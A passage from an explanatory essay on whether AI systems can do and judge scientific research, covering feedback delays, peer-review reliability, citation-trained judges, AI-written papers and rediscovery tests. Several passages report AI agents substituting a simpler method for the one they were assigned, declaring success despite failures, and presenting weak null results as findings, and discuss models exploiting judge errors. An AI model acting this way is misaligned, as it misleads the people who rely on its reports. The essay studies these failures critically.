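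Experiments were also used to test AlphaFold. Since 1994, the CASP competition has asked entrants to predict protein structures that experimenters have worked out but not yet published. AlphaFold's win in 2020 was clear because its predictions could be compared with these measurements. Its developers could verify their work quickly because other researchers had already done the slow part, determining roughly 180,000 structures by experiment.

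Nielsen exaggerates a little when he says that AlphaFold "really isn't about AI". Its rivals had access to the same public data and did much worse, so the model clearly mattered. But he is right that AlphaFold depended on existing measurements, so developers can't easily repeat its success in a field where nobody has made such measurements.

Having many measurements isn't enough by itself either. The main database of inorganic crystals has about 200,000 entries, slightly more than the number of protein structures Nielsen mentions. The A-Lab still made mistakes, because the predictions it relied on left out disorder, which is common in real crystals.

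### How many corrections fit into a year

In a sequential search, the scientist waits for each result before choosing the next experiment. If she can make that choice immediately, the number of corrections in a year is 365 divided by the delay in days:

| Delay | Example | Corrections in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | A short simulation | 52,560 |
| 2 weeks | An experiment on cultured cells | 26 |
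| 5 years | A long clinical trial | 0.2 |

Training a model through 1,000 rounds of feedback would take about a week with the simulation, 38 years with the cells and 5,000 years with the trials. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026) similarly contrasts mathematics, where programs can check candidates almost at once, with biomedicine, where feedback is sparse, delayed and noisy.

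Running experiments in parallel can make up for some of the delay. Suppose a drug starts to work at some dose between 0 and 1,000 milligrams, and a two-week experiment shows whether a given dose is high enough. Testing *k* doses at once divides the remaining range into *k* + 1 parts, so after *n* rounds the uncertainty is

$$\frac{1000}{(k+1)^n} \text{ milligrams}$$

To find the dose to within a milligram, a laboratory can therefore choose between:

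| Doses tested at once | Rounds | Total experiments | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 weeks |
| 31 | 2 | 62 | 4 weeks |
| 999 | 1 | 999 | 2 weeks |

The laboratory saves time by doing many more experiments at once. This works when the scientist can list every possible answer in advance, but less well when an unexpected result changes the question. In its first round, Robin found that one drug helped retinal cells clear away debris. It then suggested measuring which genes the drug affected, and proposed related drugs for the second round. FutureHouse could have tested all those drugs at the start, but it would have had no reason to choose them. GPT-5's 36,000 recipes came in only six rounds, so it had five chances to use the results of one round to plan the next.

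Parallel experiments on one machine, such as Genesis with its 1,000 bioreactors, also tend to share that machine's systematic errors.

A simulation can replace an experiment only as far as its assumptions are reliable, as one of the A-Lab's failures shows. Whenever the A-Lab tried to make the lanthanum manganese oxide La₅Mn₅O₁₆, it got another, LaMnO₃. Calculations had predicted that LaMnO₃ would be highly unstable, although chemists make it routinely. With a more accurate energy for LaMnO₃, the target would probably have looked unstable, and the A-Lab might never have tried to make it. *From prediction to realization* counts millions of inorganic structures that AI has identified and that should be stable, but laboratories had made only several hundred of them.

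Simulations are still useful for deciding what to test first. When good candidates are rare, a simulation that discards 90% of the bad ones and keeps nearly all the good ones reduces the number of laboratory experiments needed to about a tenth, though each experiment takes as long as before.

Researchers can also shorten the delay by measuring something that responds sooner, but then they are testing a different claim. Robin's cell experiments took days or weeks and showed that ripasudil helps retinal cells clear away debris, but not that it prevents blindness. Dry macular degeneration usually develops over years, so even a large trial would have to follow patients long enough to see whether their sight declines more slowly.

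## Using expert or model judgement where no test exists

Someone has to decide whether to pay for a large trial of ripasudil before anyone knows whether it prevents blindness. Funders and journal editors often face decisions like this, and they usually ask experts. Dwarkesh Patel's idea of building scientists' taste into models would let a developer automate this step. The model would have to learn from a measurable proxy for scientific value, such as a referee's score or a citation count, and could reproduce that proxy's faults.

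### Two committees judging the same papers

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has twice measured how well its referees agree. In 2014 and 2021 the organisers picked about 10% of submissions at random and sent each one to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the first experiment, and Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, describe the second:

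| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted, or the authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Share of papers with different decisions | 26% | 23% |
| Share of acceptances that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

If the 2021 committees had accepted the same number of papers at random, they would have disagreed about 35% of papers and rejected 77% of each other's choices. They actually disagreed about 23% of papers, which falls to 16% after allowing for the many disagreements over borderline papers. They agreed least about which papers were best. One committee chose 29 for a talk or special mention and the other chose 25, with three in common, compared with about one expected by chance.

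These figures give a rough idea of how reliable a committee is as a verifier. Suppose that 22.7% of the papers deserved acceptance, which is the average share that the committees accepted, and that the two committees made independent errors. The true-positive rate *t* and false-positive rate *f* must then fit both the share that one committee accepted and the share that both accepted:

$$0.227\,t + 0.773\,f = 0.227 \qquad 0.227\,t^2 + 0.773\,f^2 = 0.112$$

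The solution is that a committee accepts about 68% of good papers (*t*) and about 9% of the others (*f*). These rates are tolerable when nearly a quarter of the papers are good. If only 10 in 1,000 were good, a committee would accept about 7 of those 10 and about 90 of the other 990.

The true error rates could be higher, because two committees can make the same mistake. Cortes and Lawrence point out that committees that chose papers by counting their references would agree but wouldn't choose the right papers.

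Cortes and Lawrence also estimated how much of a score reflects one reviewer's opinion. After they corrected for harsh and generous reviewers, the part of the score shared by all of a paper's reviewers had a variance of 1.28, and the part particular to each reviewer had a variance of 1.27. Averaging three independent opinions should cut the second variance to a third, so the two committees' average scores should have had a correlation of 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/3), or about 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55. One possible reason is that reviewers discuss papers and influence each other, so three reviewers add less information than three independent ones would.

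Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often other researchers had cited the papers. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' scores and citations was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the rejected papers they could trace, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

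This conclusion may be slightly too harsh, because the accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and a correlation usually shrinks when the sample covers a narrow range. Height, for example, strongly affects who becomes a professional basketball player but is a poor guide to which professional is best. Still, a developer who wants a model to pick out the very best ideas needs a proxy that works at the top of the range, and referees' scores did badly there in both experiments.

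### Papers that became influential late

Citations reflect the judgements of many more people than a committee's decision does, but they take time to accumulate. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, studied about a million papers published in 2001. They counted a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and as highly novel if it ranked in the top 1% of its field by this measure.

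Over 14 years, highly novel papers had 40% higher odds than comparable papers of being among the 1% most cited in their field and year. But in the first three years they were less likely than other papers to be in that group. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to show an advantage. Highly novel papers also tended to appear in less prestigious journals, and their extra citations came mostly from other fields.

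The measure is crude, because a paper can have a new idea and an ordinary reference list. Unusual combinations are also a poor way to predict big hits. If an ordinary paper has a 1% chance of becoming one, 40% higher odds raise this to only about 1.4%. The results are more useful as a warning against training a model on early citation counts, because it would learn to give low scores to the papers most likely to become important later.

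Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, measured the delay itself in 22 million papers. They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year, and add up how far the paper fell below the line in between. With *c*ₜ for the citations in year *t*, *ℓ*ₜ for the height of the line and *t*ₘ for the best year, the score is

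$$B = \sum_{t=0}^{t_m} \frac{\ell_t - c_t}{\max(1, c_t)}$$

A paper whose citations rise steadily from 0 to 20 a year over ten years scores 0. One that gets no citations until year ten, when it receives 20, scores 90. A 1935 paper by Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen on quantum mechanics scored 2,258, and its citations began to rise sharply only in 1994. Ke and colleagues found no clear gap between such papers and ordinary ones, so late recognition is a matter of degree.

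A late rise in citations doesn't always mean that earlier judges were wrong. Niels Bohr published a reply to the 1935 paper within months, so physicists hadn't overlooked it. Another paper high on the list, from 1958, describes how to make graphite oxide. Its citations rose sharply in 2007, after physicists had learned to isolate graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, and wanted ways to produce it in bulk. A referee in 1958 could have given the method a modest score and been right by the needs of the time.

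### Training a model to predict citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) nevertheless trained a model on citations. They define taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with long-term impact. They collected about 720,000 pairs of papers. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, and one had clearly more citations. The model read their titles, abstracts and dates, reasoned about them and chose a paper. It received a reward of 1 for choosing the more cited paper and 0 otherwise.

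They then tested each pair in both orders and gave credit only if the model chose correctly both times, so random guessing would score 25%. Training raised their best model's score from 69.7% to 82.7% on 1,000 pairs. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had no such training, scored 81.6%, so the training mainly brought a small model up to the level of a leading one. The trained model scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, newer than its training data. It also improved at predicting which of two conference submissions reviewers had scored higher, from 76.8% to 88.5%.

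The model has clearly learned something general about what researchers value. Training on computer science papers alone also improved its predictions in mathematics and physics, and smaller gains remained when both papers in a pair were linked to the same academic. These results don't show that the model can recognise an advance. In one example, it correctly chose a paper on a training algorithm over one on producing training data, partly because algorithms stay useful for longer. That is a sensible way to compare topics, but it would apply equally if the algorithm didn't work. The papers from 2025 had also had less than two years to collect citations, and highly novel work tends to do badly that early.

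Another problem with using referees' scores as training data is that AI generates some of the reviews. Ma cites a report in *Nature* that AI had generated 21% of the reviews for one major AI conference. A model trained on such scores is partly learning to predict the output of other models.

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of their judge to train a second model, which generated several follow-up ideas from a highly cited paper. The judge compared every idea with every other, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Three other language models chose the trained model's ideas over the untrained version's in 81.5% of cases.

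Much of this gain doesn't seem to depend on citations. When Tong and colleagues repeated the training with a judge that had never learned from citations, the win rate was still 73.0%. Nearly three-quarters of the improvement over a 50% win rate therefore came from training ideas to score well with an ordinary language model. Language models also did the final marking, so the ideas may have improved partly in ways that only language models rate highly. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out any of the ideas.

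### Rubrics and forecasts

A developer can also give the judge a rubric, which is a list of specific requirements. Shashwat Goel and colleagues did this in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025). One model extracted research goals and matching rubrics from published papers. A second model was trained to write research plans for those goals, and a frozen copy of its original version marked the plans against the rubrics. Machine learning experts preferred the second model's plans after training to those from before for 70% of the goals, and approved 84% of the rubrics.

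A rubric narrows the judge's task. "Does the plan compare the drug with a placebo?" is easier to answer reliably than "Is this a good plan?" But a rubric taken from a published paper reflects that paper's approach, so it may penalise a better approach that isn't in the paper. The experts also judged only the plans, without seeing whether they worked.

Forecasting avoids part of this difficulty, because the model predicts a result that someone can later check. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave a model descriptions of two methods and asked which would do better on standard tests. They trained it on 6,000 pairs from published papers and tested it on 1,585 pairs published after the underlying model's training data ended. The model, helped by a program that searched the literature, was right 77% of the time. It scored 64.4%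 on a set of language-processing questions, where human experts scored 48.9%, no better than guessing.

Accuracy fell to 63.6% on unpublished ideas, which are closer to what a research system would produce. That is still accurate enough to help someone who can run only one of two experiments. The forecasts are also easier to check than predictions of taste, because the developer can keep running some of the experiments and find out within weeks whether the forecaster is getting worse. But the model forecasts only which method will score higher, so a person still has to decide whether the score is worth improving.

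### Errors that judges miss

A judge that can't find mistakes may give a high score to a paper that is wrong. In 2025, Guijin Son and colleagues tested whether models could find 91 known errors in 83 published papers, each error serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model they tried, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of the errors, and only 6% of the problems it reported matched a known error. Some of its other objections may have been valid, since nobody had listed every error in the papers. Ma concludes from such benchmarks that models miss far too many errors to be useful as filters.

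That conclusion now looks too pessimistic for mathematics. Nie and colleagues' method found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints they examined. They also used it to check the output of an AI problem solver, and the combination helped to settle three open conjectures, with proofs that experts have confirmed. A mathematics paper contains its whole argument, but a paper about an experiment may leave out the fact that would reveal the error. OPERA's first report didn't mention the cable because nobody yet knew about it.

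Ideas can have the same weakness. In an earlier study, Chenglei Si and colleagues found that experts rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than ideas written by other experts. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), they randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out ideas from either people or the model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing the idea's source. Scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas. The model's ideas no longer scored higher, and on many measures the human ideas did.

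Some of this fall would have happened even with perfectly fair reviewers. In the 2014 NeurIPS figures, only half the variance in one reviewer's scores is shared with other reviewers. If one reviewer rates an idea two points above average, the best guess for a second reviewer's score is one point above average. The ideas that start highest therefore tend to fall furthest, and the model's ideas had started higher. But the experiments also exposed practical problems and poor results that nobody could have seen in a proposal. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to June 2026, likewise reports that generated ideas often look promising and then weaken when someone implements them.

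### AI-written papers

Some developers have submitted AI-written papers to ordinary peer review. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists two well-known cases. Sakana AI's AI Scientist-v2 wrote three papers for a conference workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold before the company withdrew it as agreed. Intology reported that a leading language-processing conference had accepted a paper by its system Zochi, although people had helped to prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

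These acceptances are weak evidence, because a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. The same problem arises when researchers try several analyses and report the one that works. Suppose a committee accepts 9% of undeserving papers, as estimated above, and makes its errors independently. The chance that it accepts at least one of 20 such papers is 1 − 0.91²⁰, or about 85%. Kong and colleagues put the cost of generating a paper automatically at as little as $15, so 20 papers could cost $300.

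*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) gives an unusually open account of four machine learning projects in which AI agents did most of the work. Three of the projects failed. In one, training hit time limits when it was only 1% complete, and the agent replaced the method it was supposed to test with a simpler, standard one, so any results would have concerned a different idea. Trehan and Chopra list "overexcitement that declares success despite obvious failures" among the recurring problems, and they had to tone down the claims in the paper from the fourth project.

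That paper was submitted to Agents4Science, a conference for work with AI systems as first authors, which accepted 48 of 254 submissions. A human reviewer and two AI reviewers gave it borderline scores and criticised its narrow scope. The third AI reviewer gave it the top score and found no significant weaknesses. If a developer had used only that reviewer's score as a reward, the model would have learned that the paper needed no improvement.

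### Asking the researchers who know the question best

Kirgis and colleagues wanted a better test than anonymous review, so they designed what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an AI agent the research questions from two teams' unpublished papers, without the papers or their findings. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question.

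One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model have changed in character. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful processors. They searched the literature, fixed faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to step in only for practical matters, such as a software bug, a deadline extension and a request to make the writing clearer.

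The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents had started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own first ideas, but tested them badly. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal exists, which one of the authors called "a huge leap". Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unused.

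Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and the agents gave up attractive claims when experiments contradicted them. But the agents also presented the failures of small, weak experiments as substantive findings. An honest report can therefore mislead a judge who doesn't ask whether the experiment could have detected the effect.

The agents could also consult AI reviewers, which noticed many of the faults that the human authors later criticised. One reviewer, for instance, objected that the personas agent had hand-picked the traits it studied. But the reviews mixed fatal problems like this with minor ones. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to start again with better data. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

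The agents' own reviewing program never recommended accepting either paper. Kirgis and colleagues see this as a hint that models may already be better at judging research than at doing it, which would make their judgements useful for training. They add that this test can't confirm this. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

Two papers are a small sample, and the human reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. They may also have preferred their own approaches. That preference seems unlikely to explain scores as low as 1 and 2, because many of their complaints, such as unclear writing and unjustified generalisation, were not about the agent's choice of approach. Repeating one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which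 may do better.

### Sorting drafts and rewarding a model

Suppose an AI system writes 100 drafts, five of them good, and an expert has time to read 20. If she picks at random, she will find one good draft on average. Now suppose a model judge ranks a good draft above a weak one 83% of the time. If its scores follow bell curves of equal width for good and weak drafts, the 20 it ranks highest will contain about three of the five good ones. The judge is far from reliable, but using it to choose which drafts she reads triples the number of good ones she finds, and she still makes the final decision.

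The evidence supports this use, especially for removing weak work. Conference referees were better at identifying poor papers than at choosing among good ones, and the AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study found serious faults but couldn't rank them. An editor or funder could use a model to list specific objections for an expert to check. They could also reserve some places for drafts the model ranks low, since these are likely to include highly novel work.

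Using the same judge as a training reward is much riskier because the model may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, as with flawed answer checks. A developer can catch this in mathematical answers by rechecking a sample with a more reliable method, but a more reliable check of an idea's long-term importance may take ten years.

As a middle course, Goel and Wen's work suggests rewarding a model for narrower things that people can check sooner, such as meeting a stated requirement or predicting an experiment's result. A developer who wants to reward taste itself should at least have people carry out a random sample of the model's ideas, including some that scored badly. If the judge's scores keep rising but the experiments turn out no better, the model is learning to get higher scores without producing better ideas.

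## Testing whether AI systems can find and recognise a new theory

New theories are the hardest ideas to reward, because even ten years may not be long enough to show which of them matter. Dwarkesh Patel concludes in his 2026 essay that developers can't easily use reinforcement learning to train models to make big conceptual breakthroughs. His argument is roughly this:

1. Scientists often learn only after decades or centuries which of two rival theories was more productive.
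2. Until then, the better theory may make worse predictions than its rival.
3. No reward that someone could have calculated at the time would therefore have selected the better theory.
4. Reinforcement learning needs such a reward, so it can't teach a model to find theories of this kind.

In Patel's interview *Terence Tao* (2026), Tao argues that whether an idea proves fruitful depends partly on what other people later do with it. Counting in tens, for example, is useful mainly because everyone else does it. He concludes that developers may never be able to train models to judge fruitfulness the way they train them on more local problems.

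### How well the premises hold up

The delays are real, but Patel's examples make them look longer and more typical than they are. About 150 years before Bessel measured parallax, Newton's theory gave astronomers a strong reason to believe that the Earth moves. General relativity accounted for Mercury's orbit at once and passed a new test within four years. In that test, astronomers at the 1919 eclipse checked whether the Sun bends starlight by twice the Newtonian estimate (Science 2.0, *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics*, 2026). The delay for Prout's hypothesis did last most of a century. But famous cases aren't a random sample. Nielsen told Patel that 99.9% of apparent exceptions to a theory turn out to have an ordinary cause, like the heat from the Pioneer spacecraft, and that histories of science mostly leave these cases out.

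Patel and Tao both say that Copernicus predicted less accurately than Ptolemy, which the historical tables don't support. Tao's general explanation is better than his example. An unfinished theory on the right lines can look worse than a wrong one that people have spent centuries completing. Suppose theory A misplaces a planet by 5° and can't be improved, while theory B is wrong by 6° now but would be wrong by only 0.1° after ten years' work. A system that rewards current accuracy discards B. It would keep B if it compared the theories after ten years' work on each. This is possible but would take a lot of resources, because the system would also have to support every other theory that starts badly, and most of those never improve.

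The claim that no reward would have worked is the weakest part of the argument. Patel himself mentions a reason to prefer Copernicus to Ptolemy in 1543, which is that the planets' backward motions follow from the Earth's motion. A program could have scored this as compression, meaning how much a theory shortens the description of the data. A Copernican who knows how often Mars, Jupiter and Saturn circle the zodiac can work out how often each goes backwards, so he needs three numbers where a follower of Ptolemy needs six. The same score would have favoured Tycho's system equally, but it would have ruled out Ptolemy's without any new observation.

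Human scientists also had to choose without the final test. This shows that they had some useful evidence, but not that anyone can write a program that uses it as they did. Patel accepts that scientists managed, but argues that nobody can say exactly how.

### Kepler's law and Bode's rule

Rewards based on compression or novel prediction can also select the wrong theory. Kepler's third law says that the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun. Tao points out that Kepler had only six planets to fit, so he was rather lucky to get it right. In 1772 Johann Bode popularised another rule based on the same six planets. With the Earth's distance from the Sun as the unit, it gives the distances as

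$$0.4 + 0.3 \times 2^n$$

where *n* is 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars and so on. (Mercury gets 0.4 alone.) The rule left a gap between Mars and Jupiter.

| Body | Bode's rule | Actual distance | Discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venus | 0.7 | 0.72 | Known since antiquity |
| Mars | 1.6 | 1.52 | Known since antiquity |
| Ceres | 2.8 | 2.77 | 1801 |
| Jupiter | 5.2 | 5.20 | Known since antiquity |
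| Saturn | 10.0 | 9.54 | Known since antiquity |
| Uranus | 19.6 | 19.2 | 1781 |
| Neptune | 38.8 | 30.1 | 1846 |

By 1801 the rule had made two successful novel predictions, so a developer who rewarded such predictions would have rewarded it. But Neptune later turned out to be far from where the rule put it, and Tao calls the earlier agreement a numerical fluke. Kepler's law did hold for Neptune, correctly giving it a period of 30.1^1.5, or about 165 years.

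A judge in 1801 could have seen that Kepler's law follows from Newton's theory of gravity, which also explains the Moon's motion and the tides, whereas Bode's rule was connected to nothing else. A reward that combined compression, novel prediction and links to other measurements would have been harder to earn by luck than a reward based on any one of them.

### Whether Einstein had an error to learn from

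Models usually learn by reducing the difference between their predictions and the data. Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that this can't produce a theory like general relativity, because Einstein had so little data that pointed towards it. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy thinks that a system built to reduce errors would have explained Mercury's orbit by adding the planet Vulcan. He concedes that a language model could probably have derived general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but thinks it can't invent such assumptions.

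Nielsen's history suggests that Einstein did have an error to work on, a contradiction between two theories rather than a mismatch with data. Special relativity implies that no influence travels faster than light, but in Newton's theory gravity acts instantly. If the Sun suddenly moved, Newton's theory implies that its pull on the Earth would change about eight minutes before anyone on Earth saw it move. A system that compares accepted theories could find this contradiction by deduction alone.

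An AI system would still have to find the right replacement. In 1913 Gunnar Nordström published a simpler theory of gravity that also removed the contradiction, but it gave the wrong figure for Mercury's orbit and implied that starlight passing the Sun wouldn't bend. Requiring consistency narrowed the choice, and measurements of Mercury's orbit and of starlight settled it by 1919. That wait was much shorter than Patel's argument suggests, though it doesn't include the time Einstein and Nordström took to think of their theories.

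*The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) describes Zahavy's limit as debated, because laboratories have confirmed some hypotheses from Google's AI co-scientist. Those hypotheses don't seem to be strong counterexamples, because they concerned existing drugs and the spread of bacterial DNA, and Zahavy accepts that models can choose among familiar kinds of explanation.

### Where existing methods stop working

Nielsen claims that science gets stuck where its existing methods fail. If he is right, any model trained on past successes would be limited. He admits that he is overgeneralising, and some problems remain open simply because nobody has spent much time on them. By March 2026 AI had helped solve about 50 of the roughly 1,100 problems Paul Erdős left behind. Tao says almost all of the 50 had practically no literature, and that the typical solution combined an obscure technique with a known result. He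 contrasts them with papers in leading mathematics journals, where existing methods typically solve about 80% of the problem and the author has to invent a technique for the rest.

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues make a similar distinction for physics in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026). Their examples of AI discoveries include new solutions, such as AlphaFold's predictions, and new equations, such as a formula for the concentration of dark matter. For new mathematical frameworks, they list human discoveries such as calculus and field theory, but put a question mark for AI.

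Patel's argument applies mainly to this last category, but most scientific work is not of that kind, and models already do well when someone else has set the problem. Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* reports that an OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems, and that when it disagreed with the experts, they sometimes found mistakes in their own solutions. The physicist Suvrat Raju told the outlet that current models still lack the taste to choose worthwhile questions. In The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*, John Sous of Yale says he expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however hard, but is less sure about research that begins with something confusing.

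### BACON and the choice of variables

It could take a century to learn whether an AI system has found a good new theory, so researchers test whether systems can rediscover theories that scientists already accept. One of the earliest systems tested this way was BACON, a program that Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and their colleagues developed from the late 1970s. It looked for laws in tables of numbers by following a few simple rules. When two quantities rose together, it calculated their ratio, and when one rose as the other fell, it calculated their product. If a quantity stayed constant, BACON reported a law.

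These rules are enough to find Kepler's third law. Let *D* be a planet's distance from the Sun and *P* its period in years:

| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Saturn | 9.54 | 29.46 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

*D* and *P* rise together, so the program computes *D*/*P*. *D*/*P* falls as *D* rises, so the program multiplies them and gets *D*²/*P*. This rises as *D*/*P* falls, so the program multiplies these two terms and gets *D*³/*P*², which is constant.

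The program took three steps because its designers had given it the right two columns of data. Nobody had told Kepler which quantities to compare, and he spent years on the regular solids and on musical harmonies. With 20 quantities to consider, there would have been 190 pairs to try. He also had to use Tycho's observations to work out more accurate figures for the relative sizes of the orbits than the ones he started with, which were Copernicus's. Once someone has chosen the variables, finding the formula evidently doesn't require Kepler's ability. Simon and Yulin Qin later gave students the two columns without telling them what the numbers represented, and 4 of 14 found the law.

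### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Newer models can start from much rawer data, but they may predict it well without finding the law behind it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the planets' future positions very accurately. They then trained it briefly to predict the force on each planet, and used a program to find the formula that best described its answers. If the model had learned Newton's theory, the formula should have been

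$$F = \frac{G\,m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The formulas they got made no physical sense and differed from one sample of solar systems to another. The model seems to have relied on a collection of shortcuts, much as an astronomer can add epicycles until the predictions fit.

The failure may be due more to the model's design than to its type. In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Ziming Liu and colleagues changed how a similar network represented positions and trained it on slightly noisy data. The network then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also limited its input to a planet's most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of the force. A model given a long stretch of an orbit can fit a curve to it, but one given only the last few positions has to work out how the motion is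 changing.

This is an impressive result, but Liu and colleagues chose what to hide from the model already knowing that Newton's theory predicts a planet's next position from its current position and velocity. Someone looking for an unknown law wouldn't know what to hide, so this choice gave the model some of the same help that the two columns gave BACON.

### Prediction and insight in current agents

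*EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current AI agents can find explanations as well as predictions. Geng and colleagues worked with scientists to prepare 26 problems in six fields, each starting from observations that had surprised experts. One is about why Antarctic ice deforms differently when stretched than when squeezed. An agent had four hours to run simulated experiments, then submitted an explanation and a program that made predictions. Geng and colleagues scored the predictions on new data, and two other models judged how many of 306 insights, such as why the ice's resistance depends on direction, someone could derive from the explanations.

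| | Predictive accuracy | Insights supported | Problems where the explanation broke a basic constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 |
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 |

The two models were equally accurate, although one supported far more insights and the other broke fewer constraints. This is strong evidence against using prediction alone as a reward, because such a reward would have rated the two models the same.

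The comparison with people is less fair. The human entry was the best published work on each problem. That work had taken much longer than four hours, and the insight questions came partly from it. The agents could have seen some of this research during training, since Geng and colleagues blocked access to it only during the test. But that should have raised their scores, so it can't explain why they found so few insights. Geng and colleagues think the agents concentrated on improving their predictions and explored too few different ideas.

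*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) scores explanations by dividing the main finding of a known paper into smaller discoveries and checking for each one. This gives credit for partial progress but favours the route the original scientists took.

### Models that have read only old text

A modern language model is trained on text about relativity, so if it produces the theory, that doesn't show it would have discovered it without that text. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), instructing a model to behave as if its knowledge ended earlier doesn't reliably remove what it learned from later text. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, instead removes the technical terms and presents known discoveries as puzzles, though a model might still recognise the discoveries.

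A more thorough solution is to train a model only on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on text from before 1931. It has 13 billion adjustable numbers and was trained on 260 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Michael Hla trained a smaller model, GPT-1900, to see whether it could arrive at quantum theory or relativity. The model card for one version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, lists the training stages as general text, physics texts filtered for anachronisms, worked examples and finally reinforcement learning on discovery.

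Hla reported that GPT-1900 was too small to do much real reasoning. When he described the results of landmark experiments, it sometimes wrote that light consists of definite quantities of energy, or suggested that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Einstein had these ideas in 1905 and 1907. Stating one of them is still far from producing a theory, which also requires working out what follows from the idea, as Einstein did. Someone who already knows the answer can also easily recognise a promising sentence among many bad ones.

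Leakage, meaning that later knowledge gets into the training text, is a serious threat to such experiments. According to the model card, the standard GPT-1900 includes some data from after 1900, which is why Hla also made a stricter version. Even a tiny amount may matter. His related model *GPT-1905* was trained on about 40 billion tokens. If only 0.01% of them came from misdated books, that would be 4 million tokens, or about 30 books. Old books can also have modern introductions and footnotes. The makers of talkie avoided modern AI models when converting scanned pages to text, because such models can insert present-day facts.

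*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests for leaks by measuring how surprising descriptions of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025 are to a model. Descriptions of events after the model's cutoff date should be noticeably more surprising if it has no leaks. This test would probably reveal a large leak, but it might miss one footnote about relativity. Leakage can also come from the reward, if a modern judge who already knows the answer gives a model points for moving towards relativity.

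Failures are difficult to interpret too. *Chronologic* (2026) found that talkie isn't particularly strong at writing its own answers, so a failure to rediscover relativity might show only that it writes poorly. A developer can't easily fix this with more training text, because the supply of text published before 1931 is limited. Shalyt and colleagues therefore also propose artificial worlds with hidden laws, where no leaked book can contain the answer. These would be a cleaner test of reasoning, though designers can only include laws they have thought of.

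### A proposed theory of quantum gravity

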